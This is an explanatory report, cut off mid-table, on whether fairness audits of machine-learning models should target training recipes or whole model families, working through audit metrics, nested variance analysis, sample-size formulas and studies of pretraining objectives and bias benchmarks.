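# Should fairness audits examine training recipes or whole model families?

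## What do "recipe" and "family" mean in a fairness audit?

A fairness audit measures whether a machine-learning system's errors, decisions or outputs differ between groups of people, such as women and men or speakers with different accents. A regulator may want one to check that a company complies with the law, and a buyer may want one before signing a contract. Strictly, the result applies only to the model that the auditor tested, but people often want to apply it to other models too. Suppose a hospital is choosing software that flags abnormal chest X-rays and has read an audit of one product. The vendor now offers a sibling with the same network design. Both are vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The audited model learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, while the sibling learned from X-rays that each came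 with a list of findings. The hospital needs to know whether the audit also covers the sibling.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained siblings like these in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They took vision transformers of two sizes and trained them further on chest X-rays, using three different training tasks and either a full collection of 180,300 images or a race-balanced subset. The task and the data both belong to the training recipe, which is everything developers specify before training except the architecture: the objective, the data and how they sample it, the optimiser and its schedule, the starting weights, and any later rounds of training. According to the argument for auditing recipes, the hospital cannot rely on the shared architecture and needs a new audit.

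### What an audit measures

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes three parties to an audit: the platform that hosts the model, the people who use it, and the auditor, who may be a consultant, a public regulator or the users themselves. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) describe the aim as finding groups for which the model performs unacceptably badly, or certifying that there are none. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends queries and reads the answers but cannot see the model's design, weights or training data. The auditor therefore cannot observe the model's recipe or family, and someone else has to supply both labels.

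A small invented example shows the usual measures. A lender's model approves or refuses 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 40 |
| Would default | 50 | 60 |
| Repayers approved | 45 | 30 |
| Defaulters approved | 10 | 6 |
| Selection rate (share approved) | 55% | 36% |
| True positive rate (share of repayers approved) | 90% | 75% |
| False positive rate (share of defaulters approved) | 20% | 10% |
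| Error rate (wrong decisions of either sort) | 15% | 16% |

The selection rates differ by 19 percentage points. Demographic parity, one of the oldest definitions of fairness in the survey by Caton and Haas (2020), *Fairness in Machine Learning*, requires that difference to be zero. The ratio of the rates is 36/55, or 0.65, below the 0.8 that some legal tests of selection procedures use as a cut-off. The true positive rates differ by 15 points and the false positive rates by 10. Equal opportunity requires the first of these differences to be zero, and equalized odds requires both to be zero.

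Two further measures compare error rates. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses them for speech recognition, where the error is roughly the share of words that the system gets wrong. The worst-to-best ratio divides the highest group error by the lowest, which gives 16/15, or 1.07, for the lender's model. The normalised gap divides the range of the group errors by the overall error, here (16 − 15)/15.5, or about 0.06. On both measures, the model appears to treat the two groups almost equally, although it approves far fewer people in group B. Anyone who applies an audit result from one model to another therefore has to specify the measure as well.

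In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), the same team prefers the worst-to-best ratio to a plain difference because the ratio does not depend on scale. Errors of 4% and 2% give the same ratio as errors of 20% and 10%. But the ratio can still change when a model gets worse overall. Across the training runs of Ginjala and colleagues, the ratio for accents had a correlation of 0.94 with overall error, while for gender the correlation was close to zero. Lotfinia and colleagues also point out that a gap between the worst and best groups will appear even when the model serves all groups equally well, because each group's figure is an estimate from a limited number of patients.

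They also separate two sources of a gap. A model may be worse at telling sick from healthy patients in one group, which is a failure of ranking. Or it may rank patients equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores overall, so that a shared threshold produces more true positives and more false positives in that group. Group A in the table has this pattern. A developer can change such a gap by moving the threshold, without retraining, so the gap is not purely due to the recipe or the architecture.

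Language models need other tests because much of what they produce is text rather than a decision. A paired-sentence test presents two sentences that differ in a stereotyped word and counts how often the model favours the stereotyped version, with 50% as the neutral score. In an example from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one sentence describes Italians as lazy and the other as diligent. A question-answering test asks about two people without giving enough information to choose between them. *Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026) scores this test by subtracting the number of counter-stereotyped answers from the number of stereotyped ones and dividing by the total number of answers. Neither score is a group gap in the lender's sense, since nobody gains or loses a loan. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues,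 2021) also found that many of the measures for language models are incompatible with one another.

### Where an audit can aim

An auditor can aim at any of six levels.

- An architecture family is a set of models that share a network design. *DispaRisk* (2024) uses "family" this way when it sorts image models into Inception, MobileNet, ResNet and vision transformers.
- A release family is a set of models that one developer issues under one name, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.
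- A recipe, as above, is everything about training except the architecture. Yahia and colleagues test 25 language models whose developers varied the pretraining data and kept the other settings fixed, which makes 25 recipes on one architecture.
- A training run is one execution of a recipe, and it yields one set of weights. The seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the order of the data, tells runs apart. The same paper includes ten runs of one recipe that differ only in their seed.
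- A released model is what the developer hands over, often a single run. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition at this level: NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of results, has one row for each algorithm that a developer submitted, with the date.
- A deployed system is the released model together with its threshold, settings, filters and hardware.

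The last level is easy to forget. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) observes that audits treat a trained model as a fixed decision function, although the arithmetic used to run it is part of that function. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, argue that fairness depends partly on the served system and its guardrails, because a safety filter may refuse requests about some groups more often than others. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, also consider the decisions people make with a model's output and the effects of those decisions across society.

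"Family" is ambiguous because the levels are not nested. RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, keeps the basic design of Google's BERT, but Delobelle and colleagues recount that its developers trained it for longer on far more data and dropped one of BERT's two training tasks. The two models therefore share an architecture family but not a release family or a recipe. Models in the same release family can also have different recipes. For example, Meta's Llama 3.2 comes in a base version and an "Instruct" version that received further training.

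Authors do not always say which sense of "family" they mean. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) refers to models "within the same architectural family" and gives OpenAI's GPT series as an example, though the visible links between those models are the company and the name. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the provider and the base architecture as separate factors. The distinction determines what later evidence can prove. If two models from one company treat groups alike, the cause may be their shared design, but it may just as well be shared data and training habits, which are part of the recipe.

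"Sampling" is also ambiguous. Caton and Haas use it mostly for the choice of training examples, such as drawing more from a group underrepresented in the data. Saito and colleagues use it for the way a finished model generates output, including how many words it finalizes at each step. The first is part of the recipe and is more clearly called "data sampling". The second is part of the deployed system, and this report calls it "decoding settings" from here on.

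### The argument for auditing recipes

With the levels apart, the argument takes four premises.

1. A group gap is a feature of how a trained model behaves, and the recipe shapes that behaviour along with the architecture.
2. Models of one family often differ in recipe.
3. A change of recipe, with the architecture held fixed, can move a group gap far enough to change an audit's verdict.
4. A result carries over from one model to another only if what the two share keeps the gap roughly in place.

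Hence an audit of one recipe does not settle the matter for a sibling with another, and each recipe needs its own audit.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is an empirical claim. What counts as "far enough" depends on the tolerance. A shift of two points is harmless if the auditor allows ten, but it could change the result if the first model passed by one.

The conclusion as stated is the weak form of the argument, that recipes matter and so family results do not transfer. The strong form adds that recipes matter more than families, which requires comparing how much of the variation in group gaps each accounts for. If architecture and recipe both move gaps a great deal, the weak form holds but the strong form may fail, and the hospital has to check both. If both move gaps only slightly, the recipe might still account for more of the variation, but the old audit would transfer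 well enough and the strong form would matter little in practice. If a second run of the same recipe shifts the gap as much as a new recipe does, then by premise 4 results would not transfer between runs either.

Nobody appears to have published the strong form as a general thesis. The closest statement of the weak form is in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, which concludes that "model family lineage alone cannot reliably predict ideological behavior". But it studies political stance rather than group gaps, and it attributes that behavior to the language of the prompt and the framing of the task as well as fine-tuning. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini et al., 2022) compared more than a dozen language models on detecting toxic text. Changing the amount of training data or the random starting point affected fairness even more than accuracy, and model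 size explained little of the variation. That fits the argument, but size is not the same as family in either sense.

Other advice calls for separate audits without singling out the recipe. NIST found in 2019 that the accuracy of face recognition across demographic groups depends on the algorithm, the application and the data. Patrick Grother of NIST told Biometric Update in 2020 why the institute does not average results across algorithms: "The average is not a meaningful number." A customer should know the algorithm it uses, whatever makes it different from others. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on software that estimates what students know from their answers, advises a new audit after every architecture upgrade, because the largest bias appeared in the most accurate model.

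Auditors cannot currently replace testing a model with reading its recipe. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that no theory yet predicts a model's behaviour from the characteristics of its training data, so practitioners measure bias after training and then try to reduce it. Raman and colleagues see the same gap and want the companies that supply general-purpose models to fund research on how development decisions affect fairness.

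### Why audit families at all?

The plainest reason to audit by family is that it takes less testing. Twelve of the models that Lotfinia and colleagues trained combine two network sizes, three training tasks and two mixes of data. An auditor working by architecture family might test a single vision transformer, while one working by recipe would have at least six models to test. Covering every combination takes twelve models, each feeding thirteen classifiers (one per finding), before repeating any run with a new seed. Family audits also suit what buyers know, because the release family's name is on the product while the recipe is often secret.

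There is also evidence that related models behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models from the same provider, or with the same base architecture, tend to make the same mistakes. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) compares the patterns of answers and abstentions of 30 language models from four release families, partly to measure how similar the models within each family are and how fairness changes between releases. If models in a family do behave alike, an auditor can use the result for one as a reasonable first guess about the next.

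An audit's tests can sometimes be reused on other models even when its results can't. The method in *DeepBias* (2026) generates test questions that expose social bias in one particular model that handles images and text. Questions written for one model remained effective on a newer version, a larger one and models from another release family. This is a good reason to reuse tests but a weaker reason to reuse results, since two models can both do badly on the same questions and still differ in how badly they treat a group.

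*IssueBench* (2025) provides the most striking example of similarity within a family. It compares the stances that language models take when people ask for help with writing about political issues, using a distance measure that is zero when two models take each stance at the same rate. The distance between models of different sizes from one release family stayed below 0.01. But the largest distance between any two models, whatever their family, was only 0.02, so family made little difference. Models of different sizes within a release family also usually share their training data and later training as well as their design, so their similarity supports an audit by recipe as much as an audit by family.

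## How could one show that recipes differ more than families?

To check the strong form of the argument, a researcher has to split the differences among the models into parts and compare them. The standard method is a nested analysis of variance. *Nested anova*, a chapter of an online biostatistics handbook, introduces it with two technicians who each took ten measurements from each of three rats. "Nested" means that each rat belonged to only one technician, just as each recipe below belongs to only one family.

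For group gaps, the model is:

*gap = overall mean + family effect + recipe effect within the family + run effect + measurement error*

The overall mean is the gap common to all the models. The family effect is the difference between a family's average gap and the overall mean, and the recipe effect is the difference between a recipe's average gap and its family's average. The run effect occurs because two runs of one recipe start from different seeds, and measurement error occurs because the auditor tests a limited number of people.

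A variance share describes only the differences between models, so a gap that every model has does not count towards any share. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, each model is a simple classifier that works on the output of an image encoder, a network that turns an X-ray into a list of numbers. Within hospitals, the median gap in false positive rate between race groups was 9.2 points with nine public encoders and 9.3 points with an untrained encoder with random weights. Much of that gap probably comes from what all the models share, such as the patients, the labels and the way the researchers set the thresholds. Even if recipes explained nearly all the differences between such models, a hospital that switched recipes could still have most of the gap.

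### A worked example

Suppose a researcher audits twelve models from two families. Each family has three recipes, and the researcher trained each recipe twice. The gaps are invented and are in percentage points.

| Family | Recipe | Run 1 | Run 2 | Recipe average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| A | 2 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| A | 3 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
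| B | 3 | 16 | 18 | 17 |

The overall average is 11 and the family averages are 10 and 12, so each family average is one point from the overall average. Squaring that distance and adding it up over the twelve models gives a sum of squares of 12 for family. Within each family, the three recipe averages are 5 points below the family average, equal to it, and 5 points above it. Eight of the twelve models use a recipe whose average is 5 points away, so the sum of squares for recipe is 8 × 25 = 200. Each run is one point from its recipe's average, so the sum of squares for runs is 12.

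| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 12 | about 5% | 1 | 12 |
| Recipe within family | 200 | about 89% | 4 | 50 |
| Run | 12 | about 5% | 6 | 2 |

Recipes seem to matter far more than families here, but the comparison is slightly unfair because six recipes have more opportunities to differ than two families do. The mean square corrects for this by dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent comparisons it contains.

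A mean square includes variation from the levels below it. Recipe averages would differ a little even if all recipes were equivalent, because each average comes from only two runs. Subtracting the variation between runs gives an estimated variance of (50 − 2)/2 = 24 for recipes, compared with 2 for runs. For families, subtracting the variation from recipes and runs gives (12 − 50)/6, or about −6. A variance cannot be negative, so the convention in *Nested anova* is to set it to zero. The estimate is negative because the two families are closer together than would typically happen by chance. Recipes vary so much that two families of three recipes each would often differ by about 4 points just because of which recipes they happened to contain. On these estimates, recipes account for 92% of the variance, runs for 8% and families for none.

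The researcher in this example audited each run once, so the last line of the table mixes run effects with measurement error. To separate them, the researcher would have to test the same run on more than one sample of people.

### Two tests of the family difference

Family B's average gap is 2 points larger than family A's. To test whether chance could explain this difference, statisticians divide the mean square for family by the mean square for a source of chance variation. The result, called F, should be near 1 if families make no difference. A nested design has two possible divisors, and they lead to opposite conclusions.

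| Divisor | F | Value needed at the 5% level | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes within families (50) | 12/50 = 0.24 | 7.71 | No detectable difference |
| Runs (2) | 12/2 = 6.0 | 5.99 | Just significant |

Dividing by the run mean square is right for someone who cares only about these six recipes. A buyer choosing from a fixed list of six products, for example, may want to know whether the B products have a larger average gap than the A products, beyond what retraining would produce. They do, but only barely. Dividing by the recipe mean square is right for someone who treats the six recipes as a sample of those developers could use and wants to draw a conclusion about families in general. An auditor who hopes to apply a family's result to another model in that family with a new recipe needs this second test, which gives no evidence that the families differ.

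Penn State's *Random Effects and Introduction to Mixed Models*, a course text, makes the same distinction with four brands of battery. Brand is a "fixed" effect if the researcher chose those four because they are the ones of interest, and the conclusions then cover only them. It is a "random" effect if the four are a sample of all brands, and the conclusions then extend to the rest. SAS's *Error Terms in F Tests*, a manual page for a statistics package, gives the matching rule for nested experiments. Every test has the same divisor if the effects are fixed, but if they are random, the divisor for each factor is the mean square of the factor nested directly inside it.

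Using the smaller divisor for a general claim is a common mistake called pseudoreplication. The technicians had 30 measurements each, but those came from only three rats, and measuring the same rat again reveals little about other rats. The same mistake can occur in a fairness study with thousands of test questions or dozens of seeds, because a general comparison of two families with three recipes each still depends on six recipes. In the worked example, the general test would detect a difference between the families only if it exceeded 11 points, whereas 2 points is enough for the closed list.

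The same reasoning applies to spending a training budget. By the formula in *Nested anova*, the best number of runs per recipe is the square root of (cost of preparing a recipe × run variance) / (cost of a run × recipe variance). With a run variance of 2 and a recipe variance of 24, one run per recipe is best unless preparing a recipe costs more than twelve times as much as running it. The money should go to more recipes rather than repeat runs, though some recipes still need a second run to separate the effect of a recipe from the effect of its seed.

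### Why the shares depend on the choice of models

A variance share depends on which models the researcher chose to compare. If the researcher had picked milder recipes, with averages 1 point from the family average instead of 5, the sum of squares for recipes would fall from 200 to 8, and the shares would become about 38% for family, 25% for recipe and 38% for runs. If the researcher had kept the original recipes but picked a different second family, with gaps 10 points larger than those of family B, family would account for 67% and recipe for 31%.

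Without making an error, a researcher can attribute a large share of the variation to recipes by including one absurd data mix, or a small share to families by comparing near-identical transformers. The shares are informative when the recipes and families resemble those that a buyer or regulator will encounter. Researchers should also report the shifts in percentage points.

Having few families to compare is a separate weakness. In the Penn State text's battery example, the estimated variance between brands is 9.9, based on four brands, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 51. Taking more measurements per group does not solve the problem. Another example in the same text has 192 temperature readings from only four manufacturing plants, and the standard error of the variance between plants is about as large as the estimate itself. The uncertainty is even greater with two families, because the 95%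 interval for a variance estimated from two normally distributed values runs from about a fifth of the estimate to about a thousand times it. A study with two or three architectures can show that recipes matter, but it can hardly establish how much architectures matter in general.

### Released models and crossed designs

Comparing models that companies have already released avoids the expense of training twelve large ones, but released models usually differ in recipe as well as architecture. If one company's convolutional network has a gap 8 points larger than that of another company's vision transformer, the nested model cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of recipe. The family effect then includes any average difference between the two companies' recipes, which can make architecture look more important than it is. It can also make architecture look less important, if the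 company with the worse architecture has the better recipe and the two effects cancel.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. A buyer who only wants to predict the gap of a company's next model can use the company's name without knowing why it works. But a regulator who concludes from the same data that vision transformers are fairer than convolutional networks may be wrong.

A crossed design avoids this problem by training every architecture with every recipe. Suppose the recipes numbered 1 in the table are the same recipe, used on architectures A and B, and likewise for 2 and 3. The same twelve gaps now support a much firmer conclusion. Under each recipe, the gap is exactly 2 points larger on architecture B than on A. The large differences between recipes cancel out of this comparison, so they no longer hide the effect of architecture. Moving from recipe 1 to recipe 3 also adds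 10 points to the gap on either architecture.

Crossing also shows whether a recipe's effect depends on the model family, which statisticians call an interaction. A data mix might narrow the gap in a convolutional network and widen it in a transformer. An auditor would then have to test the combination, because a result for the family or the recipe alone would not transfer. However, "the same recipe" is hard to define across architectures. A learning rate that works well for one network may work badly for another, in which case part of the apparent effect of architecture is due to poor tuning.

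Lotfinia and colleagues come close to this design. They ran twelve combinations of objective, network size and data with one seed, and repeated the three objectives with two more seeds on the smaller network. On the full data, switching the objective changed the race gap in false positive rate by a median of 4.1 points. Across three seeds of the same objective, the largest and smallest gaps differed by a median of 1.3 points. The range of three runs tends to be wider than the difference between two, so if anything this comparison understates the effect of the objective relative to the seed.

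But the runs that paired X-rays with reports also used half as many images per update as the others, and a different learning-rate schedule. These differences don't affect the claim about recipes, because they are part of the recipe, but they weaken the claim that the objective itself caused the shift. The study also reports no paired comparison of the two networks, which are in any case two sizes of one design. It is good evidence that changing the recipe can move a gap more than changing the seed does, but it is not evidence about whether recipes matter more than architectures. Ginjala and colleagues apply a small three-by-three decomposition to speech recognition.

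### How large a gap would a fair model show?

So far the example has taken each gap as given, but chance can produce a gap even when a model is fair. If a model's true detection rate for sick patients is 80% in every group, and an audit includes 50 sick patients per group, the measured rates of two groups will typically differ by about 6 points. With four such groups, the best and worst rates will typically differ by almost 12 points. This chance gap grows as the groups become smaller or more numerous.

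Lotfinia and colleagues calculate the expected size of that chance gap for each model. They randomly draw a new set of patients from the test set, with replacement, keeping each patient's images together. For each group, they subtract the error rate in the full test set from the rate in the new set. This removes any real difference between the groups, so the remaining changes are sampling noise. The highest change minus the lowest is therefore a gap that a fair model could have shown. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the average as the gap expected by chance. The measured gap is evidence of a real difference only if few of the 1,000 chance gaps are as large.

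One of their models looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It wrongly flagged 34% of X-rays without the condition from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic or Latino patients. This 23-point gap is far larger than the 2.6 points expected by chance. The model's ranking of sick above healthy patients also seemed to differ between race groups, by 0.041 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but chance could easily have produced that difference.

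The reference is reliable only if it accounts for chance correctly. Many patients have several X-rays, and images of the same person resemble each other. To see how much this matters, the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. When they resampled patients, about 5% of the tests for false positive rate gave a false alarm, as intended. Treating each image as independent, which is the same pseudoreplication error as in the rat example, raised this to 52%.

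Pooled data can mislead in the same way as released models. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients came from one hospital, and most of the Asian patients came from the other. 40 of 117 models showed a significant race difference in ranking over the pooled patients, but none did within either hospital. The apparent race differences may therefore have come from differences between the hospitals.

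Someone also has to decide what a fair world would look like. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026), which deals with decisions about people in different places, describes a fair reference world in which outcomes may vary between areas but may not depend on the protected attribute or on direct proxies for it. The finer the areas, the more variation this world allows. The choice of reference changes how unusual the measured disparity looks, but not the disparity itself.

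For language models, the random choice of words adds another kind of noise. A common test changes only a patient's described group in a medical case and counts how often the model's recommendation flips. *Instability Floors* (2026) points out that some recommendations flip even when nothing in the case has changed. If a model orders a scan 30% of the time, its answers to two identical requests will differ in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), which is the floor for the flip rate. If the model orders the scan for 30% of one group and 40% of another, the flip rate between groups is 46%, and the average floor for the two groups is 45%. The real difference of 10 points adds only 1 point to the flip rate, because the excess over the floor equals the square of the difference (0.1² = 0.01). An auditor who compared recipes by flip rate would mostly be comparing how random the models' answers are. The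 paper recommends measuring the floor separately for each action and at the deployed system's settings.

None of these references covers the run effect. They take the trained weights as fixed, so a gap that passes the test is established for only one run. One would need a second run to find out whether the recipe regularly produces the gap.

### How many people does the audit need?

A small sample can also hide a real gap. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests audit methods on synthetic patients with known disparities, lists three explanations for a clean result. The report looks the same whether the disparity is absent, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

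Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, provide formulas for the third problem. The auditor specifies a tolerated gap, the gap that the audit should be able to detect, and the acceptable risks of a false alarm and a miss. The required number of people is then:

*n = ((z₁ + z₂) × (σ₁ + σ₂) / (gap to detect − tolerated gap))²*

For the conventional risks of 5% and 20%, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.8. The two σ terms show how much the measure varies in each group. For a selection rate *p*, σ is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). For a true positive rate *p*, the auditor must also divide *p*(1 − *p*) by the share of the group that is truly positive before taking the root, because only those people provide information about the rate.

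The invented lender from the previous section had 200 applicants, nearly the 208 or so that the formula requires to detect its 19-point gap in selection rates with no tolerance. Detecting the 15-point gap in true positive rates requires about 430, or about 965 if the auditor tolerates a 5-point gap. The best split takes roughly 62% of the applicants from group B, where the true positive rate is more variable. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues found that auditing true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many people as auditing selection rates.

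Comparing recipes or families is harder than auditing one model because it requires estimating the difference between two gaps. Suppose one lender's model has a gap of 15 points and another's has a gap of 17, a 2-point difference like the one between families in the worked example. If the auditor tests the two models on separate people, the same formula gives about 48,000 applicants per model. Testing both models on the same people reduces this number, because much of the sampling error is common to both and cancels. A researcher who wants to separate recipes from families should therefore use one test set for all models.

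Testing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, for 58 groups that combine race, gender and age. With 58 tests at the 5% level, a fair tool would produce about three false alarms. They instead limited the expected proportion of flags that are false to 10%. A study that searches many groups for the one where two recipes differ most needs a similar correction.

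### Do different audits measure the same thing?

The decomposition also assumes that the chosen measure captures the fairness people care about, which is doubtful for language models. Vladimirova and colleagues argue that fairness findings for generative models are rarely comparable across papers. Tang (2026) found in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* that irrelevant choices in prompt wording account for most of the variance in benchmark scores.

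In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) applied ten audit instruments for occupational gender bias to the same ten leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The instruments included multiple-choice questions, generated descriptions of people, reference letters and a forced choice between two equal job candidates. Eight of the instruments detected bias. The other two gave almost no signal because the models nearly always chose a neutral answer.

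The eight instruments gave inconsistent rankings of which models were more biased. Their agreement, measured with Kendall's W, was 0.07, on a scale where 0 means the rankings have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical. Random rankings would average about 0.12. Even the direction of the bias varied between instruments. Models followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely about people, but mostly favoured women when they had to choose a candidate. In a further test on social class, models chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions.

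The ten models may have been too similar to rank. To check, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models as a positive control, a case where real differences should exist. They first measured each instrument's reliability by comparing the ranking from one half of its questions with the ranking from the other half. Adding the weaker models raised reliability for several instruments, including from 0.39 to 0.71 for one based on descriptions of people. Agreement between the instruments stayed low, at 0.13 across all sixteen models and 0.11 among the six weaker ones, neither better than chance. They conclude that similarity between the models explains much of the unreliability, and that the instruments disagree because they measure different things.

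That is the better explanation of the two, but the control left out the two most reliable instruments because the researchers did not run them on the weaker models. With only nine models in the main ranking test, the study can rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. The researchers also rebuilt the instruments instead of running the original code, and used only 12 to 40 questions for each.

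The shares of variance due to recipe and family may change with the instrument. Recipe could explain most of the difference between models on forced choices and none of it in free writing, so a researcher should run the decomposition separately for each measure. Recipe and family also have little variance to explain, because differences between models made up at most 12% of the variance in scores on every instrument, and the rest was variation between questions. By the study's rough projection, reliably ranking models this similar would take about 38 questions on the hiring instrument, 248 on the one based on descriptions of people, and 1,000 on a third, which had 32.

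### When a better score is not a fairer model

A recipe can also change a score without changing much else. In *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) studied BBQ, a widely used question-answering test where the right answer is often that the text gives too little information. They took Qwen 2.5 7B with only its initial training and trained it further on a single BBQ question. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Its accuracy on BBQ rose from 79.9% to 92.9%. The developer's own version, with large-scale training on human feedback, scored 96.1%. Putting the solved question in the prompt, instead of training on it, gave 99.0%.

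Deng and colleagues traced the gain to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The one example had taught it to notice when evidence is missing and decline to choose, whatever group the question was about. The gain remained when they shuffled the answers, so the model had not just learned to pick answers by their position. Results were weaker on StereoSet, another benchmark of stereotypes, where the same training raised accuracy from 27.6% to about 40%.

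The effect appeared in five model families, though the largest gains need careful interpretation. Mistral 7B's score on BBQ rose from 0.0% to 97.8% with training. Before training, it scored zero on all five benchmarks, which is worse than guessing, so part of the improvement presumably came from learning to answer in the required format.

Abstention is also easy to teach without any material about social groups. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on its own attempts at a single unanswerable problem that was not labeled as such. Ten training steps on that problem improved the model's decisions about when to abstain more than one pass through 1,125 examples did.

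This is a problem for the argument about recipes. If one of two recipes includes a little training in abstention, the two could differ by 13 points on BBQ, and a variance decomposition would attribute the whole difference to the recipe. That would be correct, because the behaviour did change, but we would learn very little from it about how either model compares job applicants or patients when the information is sufficient and a decision is required.

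A model can still abstain from a forced-choice test by refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every question in the forced-choice hiring test, so Guey and colleagues had to leave it out of the ranking, although they consider refusal arguably the right response. They suggest reporting the refusal rate separately, alongside the bias score. Scoring a refusal as the least biased answer would reward models for not responding, and scoring it as neutral would treat a developer's policy as a measurement of bias.

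## Does the pretraining objective change how a model treats groups?

The pretraining objective is the model's training task before anyone adapts it to a particular use. In the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, changing the objective shifted the race gap in false positive rate more than changing the seed did. None of their three objectives requires the network to identify a patient's race, so the effect must be indirect, through the features that each objective leads the network to learn.

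### How an objective could affect groups

During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on a task. The network turns each image, recording or sentence into a list of numbers called a representation. Features of the input that help with the task become part of this representation, while those that don't help tend to fade. Four common objectives lead networks to keep different features.

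- In supervised training, the network predicts a label that a person attached to the input. This rewards anything that predicts the label, including the labellers' prejudices.
- In contrastive training, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same image and to tell them apart from other images. This rewards anything distinctive that survives the alterations.
- In masked reconstruction, the network fills in a hidden part of the input. This rewards anything that helps to guess the missing part, such as the fact that people in the training photographs of kitchens are usually women.
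- In next-token prediction, the network guesses the next word or word fragment from the earlier ones. This rewards similar regularities, but the network can use only what came before.

The contrastive training in the X-ray study randomly changes the brightness and contrast of half the images, so encoding them does little to improve the network's performance on the training task. A network trained to reconstruct missing pixels, however, has to encode brightness. Brightness is related to skin tone in photographs of people, so if both networks were trained on such photographs, the reconstruction network would probably encode skin tone more strongly.

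Contrastive training can also have the opposite effect. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) points out that this training makes recordings as easy to tell apart as possible, which reinforces any demographic regularities in the data. Accent and pitch help distinguish speakers, and the training doesn't remove them unless the developer alters them on purpose.

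A group cue in the representation causes no gap until a later classifier relies on it. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, work out when that happens for speech. Some directions in the representation carry the meaning of an utterance, and others carry the speaker's voice. "Leakage" measures how much the two sets overlap, from 0 if they are at right angles to 1 if they coincide. For a simple classifier that uses only the meaning directions, they prove that

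*average squared disparity = leakage × (distance between the groups)² / number of directions*

where the disparity is the difference between the classifier's average outputs for two groups. Quadrupling the leakage therefore doubles the typical disparity, even though the classifier is only trying to read the meaning.

One study tested ten speech encoders on 28,800 synthetic clips, with each of 120 sentences spoken in 24 voices and ten styles. Disparity and leakage had a correlation of 0.93, which is less impressive than it sounds because the formula already links the two if its assumptions hold. The encoders also differ in data, size and architecture, so the correlation does not show that their objectives caused the leakage.

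The repair that Shamsaie and Modarressi propose is closer to a test of the objective. They left the encoders' weights unchanged and trained a small add-on with a penalty on leakage, which cut leakage by 72% and roughly halved the gaps. But they also balanced the voices in each training batch, so the new objective may not account for all of the improvement.

The effect of an objective can also depend on when training stops. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a single run of a small image network on photographs of celebrities. As a check during training, a simple classifier used the network's representation to predict whether annotators had labelled each face attractive. After 49 passes through the data, the classifier was 72.0% accurate and the gap in its error rates between men and women was 3.2%. After 200 passes, accuracy had risen to 75.8%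 and the gap to 31.7%, possibly because the objective applied to the output of an extra block of layers that developers discard after training, so nothing directly constrained the representation the classifier used. Two objectives could therefore rank differently on fairness depending on when the developer stopped each run.

### Opposite associations from the same images

The best-known comparison of objectives in vision, *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023), examined six transformers. DINO, MoCo and MSN learned to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. BEiT and MAE learned by masked reconstruction, and iGPT learned to predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. According to the paper, all of them were trained on ImageNet-21k except MoCo, which was trained on the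 smaller ImageNet-1k.

The researchers used an association test with two groups of people and two sets of attribute images, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each picture of a person gets a score, which is its representation's average similarity to the pleasant images minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the people. It ranges from about −2 to 2, and a positive value means the first group lies closer to the first attribute. Four of the fifteen tests show how much the results vary.

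| Association tested | DINO | MoCo | MSN | BEiT | iGPT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 0.38 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
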